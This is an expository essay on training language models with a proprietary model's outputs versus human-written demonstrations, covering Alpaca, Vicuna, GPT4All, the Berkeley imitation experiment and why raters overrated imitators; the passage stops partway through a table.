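# Training on a Proprietary Model's Outputs Versus Human-Written Demonstrations

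## What demonstrations are and how the ChatGPT imitators were made

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). On its own it only continues text. To turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, a developer trains it further on example answers to the kinds of requests users make. People can write those examples, but a stronger model that already works as an assistant can write them for a small fraction of the price. In the spring of 2023, several groups used such model-written examples to build cheap imitations of OpenAI's commercial models. The two methods are nearly the same apart from the source of the answers, so one can ask fairly precisely what a human author adds.

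### From base model to assistant

Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it hasn't been specifically trained to respond to a question with an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. They showed GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, a few lines of code and asked what the list called C was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if continuing an exam paper. It did answer the question on about half of its attempts, so it was able to answer but didn't do so reliably.

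Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the second stage. The developer collects demonstrations, each a prompt paired with an example answer, and adjusts the base model's parameters so that it gives the example answers a higher probability. For one demonstration, the quantity that training pushes down (the loss) is

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

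Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the example answer, and *y_t* is the *t*-th of its *T* tokens. *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and *p_θ* is the probability that the model gives a token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the example answer. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gives probability 0.01 adds 4.6. So training adjusts the model most where the example differs from what the model would have written.

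The expression has no term for who wrote the answer or whether it is true, so a contractor's careful correction and a fluent mistake by ChatGPT enter it in the same way.

SFT also takes far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that fine-tuning their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640, about 740 times as much.

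### The human-written route: InstructGPT

To get its demonstrations, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank several model answers. The researchers also marked the candidates' own answers to delicate prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. The cut-offs, 75% agreement and an average mark of 6, were not strict. None of the criteria tested specialist knowledge. Those who passed took an onboarding course, received detailed written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 17 had at least an undergraduate degree and 17 agreed that the pay was fair.

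At first the contractors had to write the prompts too, because few customers were sending GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. Some of the contractors' prompts were arbitrary tasks, some were based on uses described in applications for access to OpenAI's models, and some were an instruction with several worked question-and-answer pairs. Later, customers' own prompts became available. The contractors had to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted and skip the prompt if they could not tell. When producing training data, they prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed this order for the final evaluations.

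The resulting training set held 12,725 prompts, 11,295 from contractors and 1,430 from customers. Answers to contractors' prompts averaged 38 tokens, with a median of 18, and answers to customers' prompts averaged 88. The count of 12,725 overstates how much was written, since the researchers made several training examples out of one instruction by varying which example instruction-answer pairs the prompt included. Multiplying the counts by the average lengths, and including validation examples, gives about 620,000 tokens of answers, or somewhat under half a million words. That is a modest amount of text for 40 people, and much of the effort seems to have gone into choosing and instructing the writers and keeping them in close touch with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues give this close contact as their reason for keeping the team small.

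After training the model on demonstrations, OpenAI had the contractors rank several model answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces those that score well. In blind comparisons, the contractors preferred the final model's answers to the SFT model's, and the SFT model's to GPT-3's, even when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt. OpenAI also used this kind of reinforcement learning to train its later commercial models, so anyone who imitates one of them by SFT alone is copying behaviour that the model acquired partly by another method.

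### The imitation route: Alpaca

In imitation data, a model called the teacher writes the example answers, and a developer trains another model, the student, on them. The best-known early case is Alpaca, which a group at Stanford University released on 13 March 2023. Alpaca and its immediate successors are now obsolete, but this section describes them in detail because most of the early argument about imitation was about them and their recipe is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

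Alpaca needed a base model that academics could obtain. Meta had announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and within about a week the parameters had leaked to the public. For the demonstrations, the Stanford group adapted the method of *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), in which GPT-3 wrote its own training data and so was both teacher and student. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used separate models, with text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model of the InstructGPT line and a close relative of ChatGPT, as the teacher and LLaMA 7B as the student.

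The Alpaca pipeline started from 175 seed tasks that Wang and colleagues had written with their labmates at the University of Washington. Each task consists of an instruction and one example of it being carried out. The Alpaca group used these tasks unchanged, and they are the only human-written demonstrations in the pipeline.

To generate new tasks, the group sent the teacher requests that each contained three randomly chosen seed tasks in a numbered list, according to the script it published on its code-sharing account, tatsu-lab. The teacher continued the list, writing an instruction, any input text the instruction needed, and the answer for each new entry. Most of the changes from Self-Instruct saved money. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the teacher produced 20 instructions per call, wrote one example per instruction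 where Wang and colleagues had asked for several, and no longer handled classification tasks separately.

The script then filtered the output. It dropped instructions of three words or fewer or of more than 150, and those that mentioned things a text model cannot handle, such as images, maps, files or music. It also dropped instructions that began with "Write a program", because the teacher tended to add that phrase to tasks where it made the request ambiguous. Finally, it removed near-duplicates by comparing each new instruction with every seed and every instruction already accepted, and dropping any that scored above 0.7 on ROUGE-L against one of them. ROUGE-L is a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

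None of these tests checks whether an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues had one of their team judge 200 of their own generated examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the answer was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and every part of the example was valid in 54%. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, a much better model than the raw GPT-3 behind those figures, so a smaller share of them was presumably bad. Still, any errors text-davinci-003 made passed through the filter into the training set.

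The group ended up with 52,000 demonstrations, for which it had paid OpenAI less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips of the period, and would have cost under $100 at most cloud providers. That is 24 chip-hours, compared with the roughly 82,000 Meta used to pretrain LLaMA 7B. Alpaca's famous total of $600 excludes the cost of that pretraining and everything OpenAI spent on building the teacher model.

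Five members of Taori's group then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The group said this surprised them, given the model's size and the amount of data, but that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca's answers tended to be short, like text-davinci-003's, and that it made things up more often. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974. The group released Alpaca for academic research only. LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its outputs to develop competing models.

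### Vicuna and GPT4All

Two successors followed within weeks, and they differ from Alpaca chiefly in where the prompts came from. For Alpaca, the teacher model had generated almost all the requests as well as the answers. Vicuna, which a team from several American universities and one in Abu Dhabi released on 30 March 2023, used real conversations. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that the team collected about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing them. People had written the questions, often with follow-ups, and ChatGPT had written the replies. The team split long conversations into pieces, filtered out inappropriate or low-quality ones, and computed the loss only on the chatbot's side, so that the student learned to produce ChatGPT's turns and not the user's. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight chips and cost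 about $300. The data cost nothing, since the users had already held the conversations, but it was a biased sample, because people tend to share the exchanges that impressed them.

*GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built by the company Nomic AI. The team took prompts from three public datasets, including questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and sent them to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT that OpenAI then offered to developers. From 20 to 26 March, they gathered about a million answers. Here too they filtered the answers by form, removing refusals, malformed text and very short replies. They dropped one source entirely because many of its prompts had drawn one-word responses. That left 437,605 demonstrations, more than eight times Alpaca's number. The student was again LLaMA 7B, but the team left its original parameters frozen and trained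 only a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA that cuts the cost of fine-tuning. They spent about $800 on computing and $500 on OpenAI's fees, and a final training run cost about $100.

### Kinds of copying

All three projects tried to copy a teacher model across its whole range of behaviour, which *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) calls broad imitation. Local imitation aims to copy the teacher on one task, such as judging whether a tweet is positive or answering questions about entities in Wikipedia. Broad imitation differs partly because its training data covers much less of what the student will be asked to do. A few thousand examples may include most of what the student will see in a single task, but no comparable sample is available for everything ChatGPT can do, so the student has to behave like the teacher on a vast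 number of requests that its data doesn't cover.

Practitioners also call this kind of training distillation. Strictly, distillation means training a student on the teacher's full probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone. At each position in the answer, the strict loss includes every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the teacher gives it, while the SFT loss includes only the token in the example. Suppose a teacher, asked for Tanzania's capital, puts 0.7 on Dodoma and 0.2 on Dar es Salaam. Strict distillation trains the student on both probabilities. A student trained on text gets one of the two names, with no sign of how close the alternative was. The two methods would be nearly equivalent if the teacher answered the same prompt thousands of times, but Alpaca had a single answer for each instruction. The imitators of ChatGPT had little choice but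 to train on text, since, as Gudibande and colleagues point out, OpenAI's interface let users send any input but did not show them the next-token probabilities.

### The hope of spring 2023

In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that if a few hundred dollars could buy something close to ChatGPT, the companies that had spent millions had no "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* with a note that they disagreed. Daniel's *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau and reported that he had circulated the memo inside Google in early April. Sernau wrote that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", and that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion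 parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He also based his argument on how quickly thousands of amateurs could build on one another's work, and he called the evaluation behind Vicuna's claim to 90% of ChatGPT's quality suspect. But his timeline includes Alpaca, Vicuna and GPT4All, and his case would have been much weaker without them.

The imitators' own results gave reason to doubt how much their models had learned from the stronger ones. Anand and colleagues later tested many open models on seven benchmarks of common sense and question answering. The LLaMA 7B base model averaged 61.0. GPT4All, built on that same base model, averaged 60.3, the 7B version of Vicuna 61.0, and Alpaca 62.5. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 averaged 75.7. On these tests, training on a stronger model's answers had closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the base model and text-davinci-003.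 This was not a controlled experiment, and such benchmarks don't measure the most visible improvement from imitation, which was that the models answered requests at all. But the results leave open whether the models had acquired any of their teachers' knowledge and skill, or mainly their manner.

If the imitators learned mainly manner, the near-tie in Alpaca's blind comparison needs explaining. Either the requests were too easy to reveal a difference between the two models, or the judges could not see it. If the judges could not see it, much of the other evidence from that spring is also in doubt.

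Alpaca's demonstrations cost less than a cent each. At $15 an hour, roughly what Gudibande's group paid online workers to compare answers, a cent buys about two and a half seconds of a person's time, too little to read most prompts, let alone answer them. To justify the difference in cost, human-written answers would have to be much better training material, as measured by a student model's scores after training on each kind.

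## The Berkeley experiment: more ChatGPT data did not add knowledge

In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a controlled test of how much a student model learns from ChatGPT. Several of them had released their own imitation model, Koala, earlier that year. The Alpaca, Vicuna and GPT4All teams had each trained a model or two and compared the result with the teacher. The Berkeley group trained a series of models, varying the amount of ChatGPT data and the base model to measure the effect of each.

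The first results surprised the group. The base models often failed to follow instructions, while the imitation models stayed on task, and crowd raters often judged their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's. The group then ran benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving. Models trained on a broad sample of ChatGPT's output did no better on these than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

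### The training sets and the tests

For broad imitation, the group gathered ChatGPT output that people had already posted online, so they paid OpenAI nothing. They started with about 90,000 conversations from ShareGPT, which was also the source of Vicuna's training data. About 50,000 remained after they removed repeated queries and used a language detector to filter out non-English conversations. They added 27,000 ChatGPT answers from the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3), which pairs ChatGPT and human answers to the same questions, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on two public Discord servers. They called the combined dataset ShareGPT-Mix. Their largest training run used 150 million tokens, roughly 240 times the total length of the answers in InstructGPT's demonstrations, though the larger figure probably includes the users' side of the conversations.

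The queries were varied. The group compared each query with the one most similar to it using BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share. The average score was 8%, against 61% in Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection of tasks. The group also sorted 50 random ShareGPT queries by hand. About a third asked for a piece of writing, 16% were general questions, 16% concerned code, and 4% asked for a summary. Another 14% were not in English, so the language detector had evidently missed some.

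For local imitation, the group picked Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions that people had typed into Google, with short answers. They took ten question-answer pairs from its validation set, including one asking for the name of the bird in *The Lion King* (Zazu). They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of the ten and asked for similar pairs about "Wikipedia-like entities", with answers of just a few words. ChatGPT wrote the questions and answers for 6,000 new pairs this way, a set the group called NQ-synthetic. At twenty-odd tokens a pair, the set has well under 200,000 tokens, about a thousandth of the largest broad set.

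The students were OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. Each student went through its training data once, and the loss counted only ChatGPT's turns, as in Vicuna's training. The group trained on subsets of the broad data ranging from 0.3 million tokens to the full 150 million.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the students on Natural Questions; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from the humanities to the sciences; and HumanEval, which requires a model to write short programs that pass a set of tests. The 2024 ICLR version of their paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Before the real question, the prompt included five solved examples for MMLU, three for Natural Questions, six for GSM8K and none for HumanEval.

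### Scores against data and against base size

LLaMA 13B's scores stayed flat or fell on all these benchmarks as the group added broad data. Scores rose steadily when the group used larger base models.

The Berkeley group published most of these results as curves, but other groups' figures show roughly how far LLaMA 13B was behind ChatGPT. LLaMA 13B solved 15.8% of the HumanEval problems in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023), while the March 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 53.9% in *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2023). On GSM8K, LLaMA 13B scored 17.8% and ChatGPT scored 78.2%. The Berkeley group found no improvement on either benchmark from training on 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, even though about one in six requests in their sample was about code.

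For Natural Questions they printed the numbers. One can express each result as the share of the distance between the base model and ChatGPT that the training covered:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here *s* is the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. ChatGPT, the teacher, scored 31.

| Base model | Before training | After broad data | After local data | Gap closed by broad data | Gap closed by local data |
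|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | −50% | 36% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | −45% | 64% |

Broad data widened the gap with ChatGPT by about half at both model sizes. Local data closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one, using a tiny fraction of the text. Local data also raised scores on this benchmark more than a larger base model did. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters added 3 points to the base model's score, while training on the 6,000 trivia questions added 5 points for the smaller model and 7 for the larger.

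The ICLR version contains a second local test, with a less clear-cut result. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT summarize 200,000 passages from Reddit posts, trained students on the summaries, and tested them on news articles. They scored the output by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. LLaMA 7B rose from 22.1 to 29.2, against ChatGPT's 39.9. The broad data raised it to 28.7, almost as much, even though few of its requests were for summaries. At 13B the scores were 27.3 before training, 30.7 after broad data and 33.6 after local data. The group call the broad data's effect here slight, which understates it, since at 7B the broad data closed 37% of the gap to ChatGPT and the local data closed 40%.

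The difference may arise because a summarizer needs no facts beyond those in the article. It has to recognize what sort of text the user wants and produce it, which imitation data seems to teach well. If so, broad imitation failed on Natural Questions because the students didn't know the answers, and the size of the training set matters mainly because a larger set can contain more facts.

### The group's explanation and their advice

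The Berkeley group gave a similar explanation. They argued that ChatGPT had captured far more knowledge and ability from the web than LLaMA had, and that a set of demonstrations perhaps a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus could not make up the difference. The actual ratio was about 6,700, since Meta pretrained both LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on a trillion tokens and the largest broad run used 150 million. The group thought that matching ChatGPT broadly from such a weak base would require a far more diverse dataset, closer in size to a pretraining corpus, and they did not know whether the effort would be feasible or worthwhile.

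The Berkeley researchers base this on a view they credit to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities and fine-tuning is a light process that teaches the model to use what it already knows. On this view, a developer may even want to avoid imitating a better model, because training the weaker model on facts it lacks can teach it to guess.

The Berkeley researchers advised open-source developers to improve their base models, through larger scale, better pretraining data or other means, and not to expect much from more imitation data. They thought a developer who already had a strong base model could still use imitation to avoid paying people to write demonstrations.

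The Berkeley researchers expected that a company with a lead in data, computing power or algorithms could keep it, since imitators could not cheaply close a large gap in base models. A company that fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on its own private demonstrations was more exposed, because a rival with an equally good base model could copy the resulting behaviour from its outputs. So in their view, what InstructGPT learned from half a million words of contractors' answers was easier to copy than its base model.

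The group softened their conclusion between the two versions. In May 2023 they called imitation "a false promise". They kept the phrase in the title of the ICLR version, but wrote in the abstract that imitation "can be useful for training models to follow instructions" and that it fell short of its promise "in many ways".

### How much of the Natural Questions result is about format

The group varied the amount of data while keeping the teacher and training recipe fixed, so the flat curves are good evidence that, up to 150 million tokens, more of the same data would not have raised LLaMA 13B's scores. It is less certain that the scores measure knowledge, especially for Natural Questions, where the figures were most striking.

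The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches one on a list, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles, so a correct answer inside a full sentence scores zero. To measure the effect of this rule, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) marked answers to 301 of the questions by hand in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. With 64 solved examples in the prompt, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%. The examples raised the exact-match score by 21 points and the human-judged score by about 4.

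That 21-point change is larger than the 14-point gap between LLaMA 7B and ChatGPT in the Berkeley table. A student trained on thousands of long, conversational answers could easily drop from 17 to 10 because it has become wordier, even if it has lost no knowledge. The group's prompt guarded against this by asking for one or two words and showing three examples of short answers. They still suspected a conflict between conversational training data and benchmarks of this kind, and left open whether mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning would prevent the drops. They report no hand-marking of the answers, which might have shown whether the student had lost knowledge or only become wordier.

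This doubt applies much less to MMLU. According to the ICLR version's appendix, the group scored it by checking which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, so wordiness did not lower a model's score. MMLU scores did not improve with more data either. I therefore consider the lack of improvement solid and the size of the fall on Natural Questions doubtful.

The gain from local data has the same weakness. Meta's own tests of LLaMA on Natural Questions show how much a base model gains just from seeing solved examples in its prompt, with no training at all:

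| Model and setting | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples (Touvron and colleagues) | 16.8 | 20.1 |
| Base model, one example (Touvron and colleagues) | 18.7 | 23.4 |
| Base model, five examples (Touvron and colleagues) | 22.0 | 28.1 |
| Base model, 64 examples (Touvron and colleagues) | 26.1 | 31.9 |
| Base model (Gudibande and colleagues) | 17 | 20 |
| After local training (Gudibande and colleagues) | 22 | 27 |

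With five examples in the prompt, the base models did about as well as they did after fine-tuning on the 6,000 ChatGPT-written pairs. With 64 examples, LLaMA 13B scored slightly above the 31 that the Berkeley group recorded for ChatGPT. Most of what the local student models learned may therefore have been the form of the expected answer. The group saw fine-tuning as a way of bringing out knowledge, but described their result as showing that a developer can distill a specific behaviour from ChatGPT far more easily than its general ability. Learning mostly the form of the answer would fit their view of fine-tuning better than their description of the result.

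The paper is inconsistent about whether its Natural Questions test included examples. The text says each prompt had three, and the ICLR appendix prints that prompt, but the caption of the results table in both versions calls the test zero-shot, meaning without examples. The base models' scores of 17 and 20 almost exactly match Meta's zero-shot figures. With three examples, they would probably fall between Meta's results for one example and for five. The table may report a test without examples, or the Berkeley prompt may have suited the base models badly. Either way, the baselines look low, which makes the local training look more effective.

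ChatGPT's score is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues gave it one example per prompt and got 39.6 for the March 2023 version and 38.8 for the June version, compared with the Berkeley group's 31. If the true target was 39, the local data closed about 23% of the gap at 7B and 37% at 13B, rather than 36% and 64%. Zheng's group also scored LLaMA 65B at 27.7 with one example, while Meta had reported 31.0. Differences of three points between laboratories are as large as the difference between the 7B and 13B base models, so these percentages are rough.

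A smaller worry is that some of the test may have leaked into the training set through the seed questions. All ten came from the benchmark's validation set, and one of them, about a song in the film *High Society*, is also the first example in the test prompt. The group removed duplicates among the generated pairs but doesn't describe comparing them with the benchmark. Still, a gain of seven points on the usual test set of 3,610 questions is about 250 more correct answers, and it seems unlikely that ChatGPT reproduced that many of the questions by accident.

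A later study gives some support to the idea that local data taught form. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) trained one model on 52,000 model-written medical demonstrations and another on only 1,000 general ones, then tested both on 216 medical questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored the general model higher on factuality and usefulness. The answers here were open-ended, so knowing the expected format helped less. But the training methods also differed. The general model used LoRA, the less compute-intensive method behind GPT4All, while the medical one used full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter.

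That difference in method mattered a good deal. Ghosh's group compared the next-token probabilities of fine-tuned models with those of their base models. After LoRA, the models mostly chose the same tokens as the base model and departed from it mainly at the start of sentences. After full fine-tuning, they departed from it throughout, and their answers were less accurate. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 demonstrations beat fully fine-tuned ones trained on 52,000 and 326,000, and LoRA models trained on the larger datasets did no better than the one trained on 1,000. The group found the same pattern in Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, and in two other families of base model, so the Berkeley result does not seem to be specific to the first LLaMA. But the falling scores may be partly due to the training method, since the Berkeley group appear to have used full fine-tuning.

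### Base models, reinforcement learning and the missing human answers

The evidence for better base models comes from only three models: GPT-2, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B. The group say in a footnote that they used size as a stand-in for quality, but GPT-2 differs from LLaMA in much more than size, since another company built it four years earlier from different data. Only the comparison between LLaMA 7B and 13B isolates size, because Meta trained both on the same amount of the same mixture of text. Meta's figures for larger models suggest that size helped some skills more than others. From 7B to 65B, GSM8K scores rose from 11.0 to 50.9, but HumanEval scores rose only from 10.5 to 23.7, less than half of ChatGPT's, even though the 65B model was also trained on 40% more text. So the advice to build better base models was sound, but a bigger LLaMA would not have been enough to match ChatGPT at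 code.

The group mention that one possible confounder is that ChatGPT may have seen some benchmark questions in pretraining, which would inflate the score the students had to reach. They also note that they used simple methods to collect data. A developer could instead query the teacher on requests that the student handles badly.

Their remaining, more serious caveat is that they trained only by supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT's text, and did not use ChatGPT to judge the students' answers for reinforcement learning. Tests of OpenAI's own models suggest how much this could matter. Zheng's group tested three successive models: the base model code-davinci-002; text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made from it by supervised fine-tuning; and text-davinci-003, for which OpenAI added reinforcement learning.

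| Benchmark | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2 | 28.2 | 38.1 |
| MMLU | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| HumanEval | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 |

The supervised step added little, and the MMLU score fell by seven points, even though OpenAI had human-written demonstrations. The large gains on Natural Questions and HumanEval came with the last model. OpenAI may have changed other things between releases, so these gains are weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The supervised result makes it less likely that the flat or falling scores in the Berkeley experiment were specific to copying ChatGPT.

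The experiment shows what adding ChatGPT's answers did to LLaMA, but not whether the same number of human-written answers would have done better, because the group trained every student on ChatGPT's answers and varied how many. The group could have tested this on a small scale, since HC3 contains human answers to the same 24,000 or so questions, but it used only ChatGPT's. Ghosh's group included two human-written sets in their training data and concluded that fine-tuning at this scale adds no knowledge, whoever writes the answers, although their main comparisons used Alpaca, the medical set and a large mixture.

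The models in the Berkeley study are long obsolete, and so is the amount of data it used. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts Alpaca's training set at about 10 million tokens, the later open dataset Tülu 3 at about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of model-written reasoning, at about 10 billion. OpenThoughts 3 is about 67 times the size of the largest Berkeley dataset and about 1% of the size of the text Meta used to pretrain LLaMA 7B, so the argument from scale has weakened as datasets have grown.

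Developers' use of such data has also changed. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes developers collecting a stronger model's answers to around a million prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The student then goes through more data generation, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. He says the teacher's answers are most useful for getting a model started in a new domain, while the later reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the final performance.

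## Why crowd raters and model judges overrated the imitators

Broad imitation had not improved the models' knowledge or coding skill on benchmarks. Their reputation came from a different kind of test, in which a person or a strong model reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The imitators came close to ChatGPT on that test.

### What the early numbers measured

Taori and colleagues ran Alpaca's blind comparison on requests that the Self-Instruct authors had collected for their own evaluation, such as writing emails and social media posts. They reported wins and losses but not the number of prompts or ties. With only 179 decided comparisons, readers' true preference rate for Alpaca might be anywhere from 43% to 58%. The requests were also easy. When LMSYS introduced Vicuna, it said the best chatbots could answer them effectively, which made it hard for people to see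 differences. The Self-Instruct authors had also written the seed tasks behind Alpaca's training data, so the test requests probably resembled the training ones.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote the 80 questions behind Vicuna's "90%", ten in each of eight categories. It read Vicuna's answer to each question beside ChatGPT's and scored both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's scores totaled 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

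That ratio is hard to interpret as a share of ChatGPT's quality. The LLaMA 13B base model got 513 marks out of 800 on the same questions, or 6.4 out of ten. On a scale where a model that often fails to follow instructions gets more than half marks, any two working assistants will look similar. GPT-4's marks for Vicuna also depended on which model it was compared with. Vicuna's total was 638 beside ChatGPT, 655.5 beside Google's Bard, 694 beside LLaMA and 704 beside Alpaca. That 66-mark spread is wider than the 55-mark gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45% of the questions, so it preferred ChatGPT's on the rest. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code or mathematics.

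### The Berkeley rating study

Gudibande and colleagues ran a more careful comparison and spent about $5,000 on ratings. They hired 71 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. All lived in English-speaking countries and had completed at least 100 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more. For each of 255 prompts, workers saw an unlabeled answer from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, in random order, and picked the better one or called them equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. The group left out prompts that resembled the training data. They also left out non-English prompts and prompts about code, because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. Excluding code was reasonable, but it removed a subject in which ChatGPT was far ahead.

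The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it includes ties. If three raters each chose at random between ChatGPT, the imitator and a tie, ChatGPT would win a majority on only 26% of prompts, and the imitator could count as "equal or better" on the other 74%.

The workers' ratings rose with the size of the base model and levelled off quickly as the group added imitation data. The benchmarks showed the same two patterns, so the workers put the imitation models in roughly the right order. But they underestimated how far the models were behind ChatGPT.

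Gudibande and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the same answers, following the Vicuna team's procedure. Its ratings showed the same two trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. The group concluded that GPT-4 might be a cheap substitute for human raters on some tasks, but that it might also share some of their biases. If it does, its agreement with the workers is only weak evidence that the workers were right.

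The group also measured how closely the imitators matched ChatGPT in form. They compared each model's answers with one set of ChatGPT answers and, for a rough ceiling, compared a second set of ChatGPT answers with the first. The last column below shows the share of the gap between LLaMA and this ceiling that training on the full 150 million tokens closed.

| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT against itself | Gap closed |
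|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Ends with a summary where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The same kind of data had widened the gap between LLaMA's and ChatGPT's Natural Questions scores. The student picked up tone first, and 20 million tokens, 13% of the full set, were enough for it to sound as confident as ChatGPT.

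One of the group's examples asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE adjusts a model's behaviour using the total reward it collects, which is a noisy signal. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which reduces the noise by estimating how good a situation is. ChatGPT's answer explained this mostly correctly. The imitation model's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but it stated that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic. It also listed "policy" and "actor" as two things to be learned, although the actor is the policy. Every claim on the list was wrong, but a reader who didn't already know the subject would have had little reason to suspect it.

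### Answers with planted faults

Imitation training changed several things at once, so the Berkeley ratings do not isolate the effect of style. The trained models also stayed on topic, which raters had good reason to reward. In 2023, two other groups came closer to isolating the effect of style by having models write answers with particular faults or in a particular tone.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used 40 of the 80 Vicuna questions, leaving out those that required special knowledge or creative writing. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each question. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some contained spelling or grammar mistakes, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. Wu and Aji reviewed the answers and edited those that didn't follow GPT-4's instructions. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga",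 a combination of flute-playing and yoga, for coping with stress.

A total of 377 Mechanical Turk workers compared every pair of versions in both orders, 5,280 comparisons in all. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early model from the company Anthropic, did the same. Wu and Aji also had 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judge a sample of 200. They call these people experts, though none of the questions needed a specialist. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a difference in rating implies an expected share of wins:

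$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

*R_A* and *R_B* are the ratings of two versions, and *E_A* is the share of comparisons that version A is expected to win, counting a tie as half a win. The formula gives these results for the published ratings.

| Expected wins for the correct answer | Crowd workers | Master's graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
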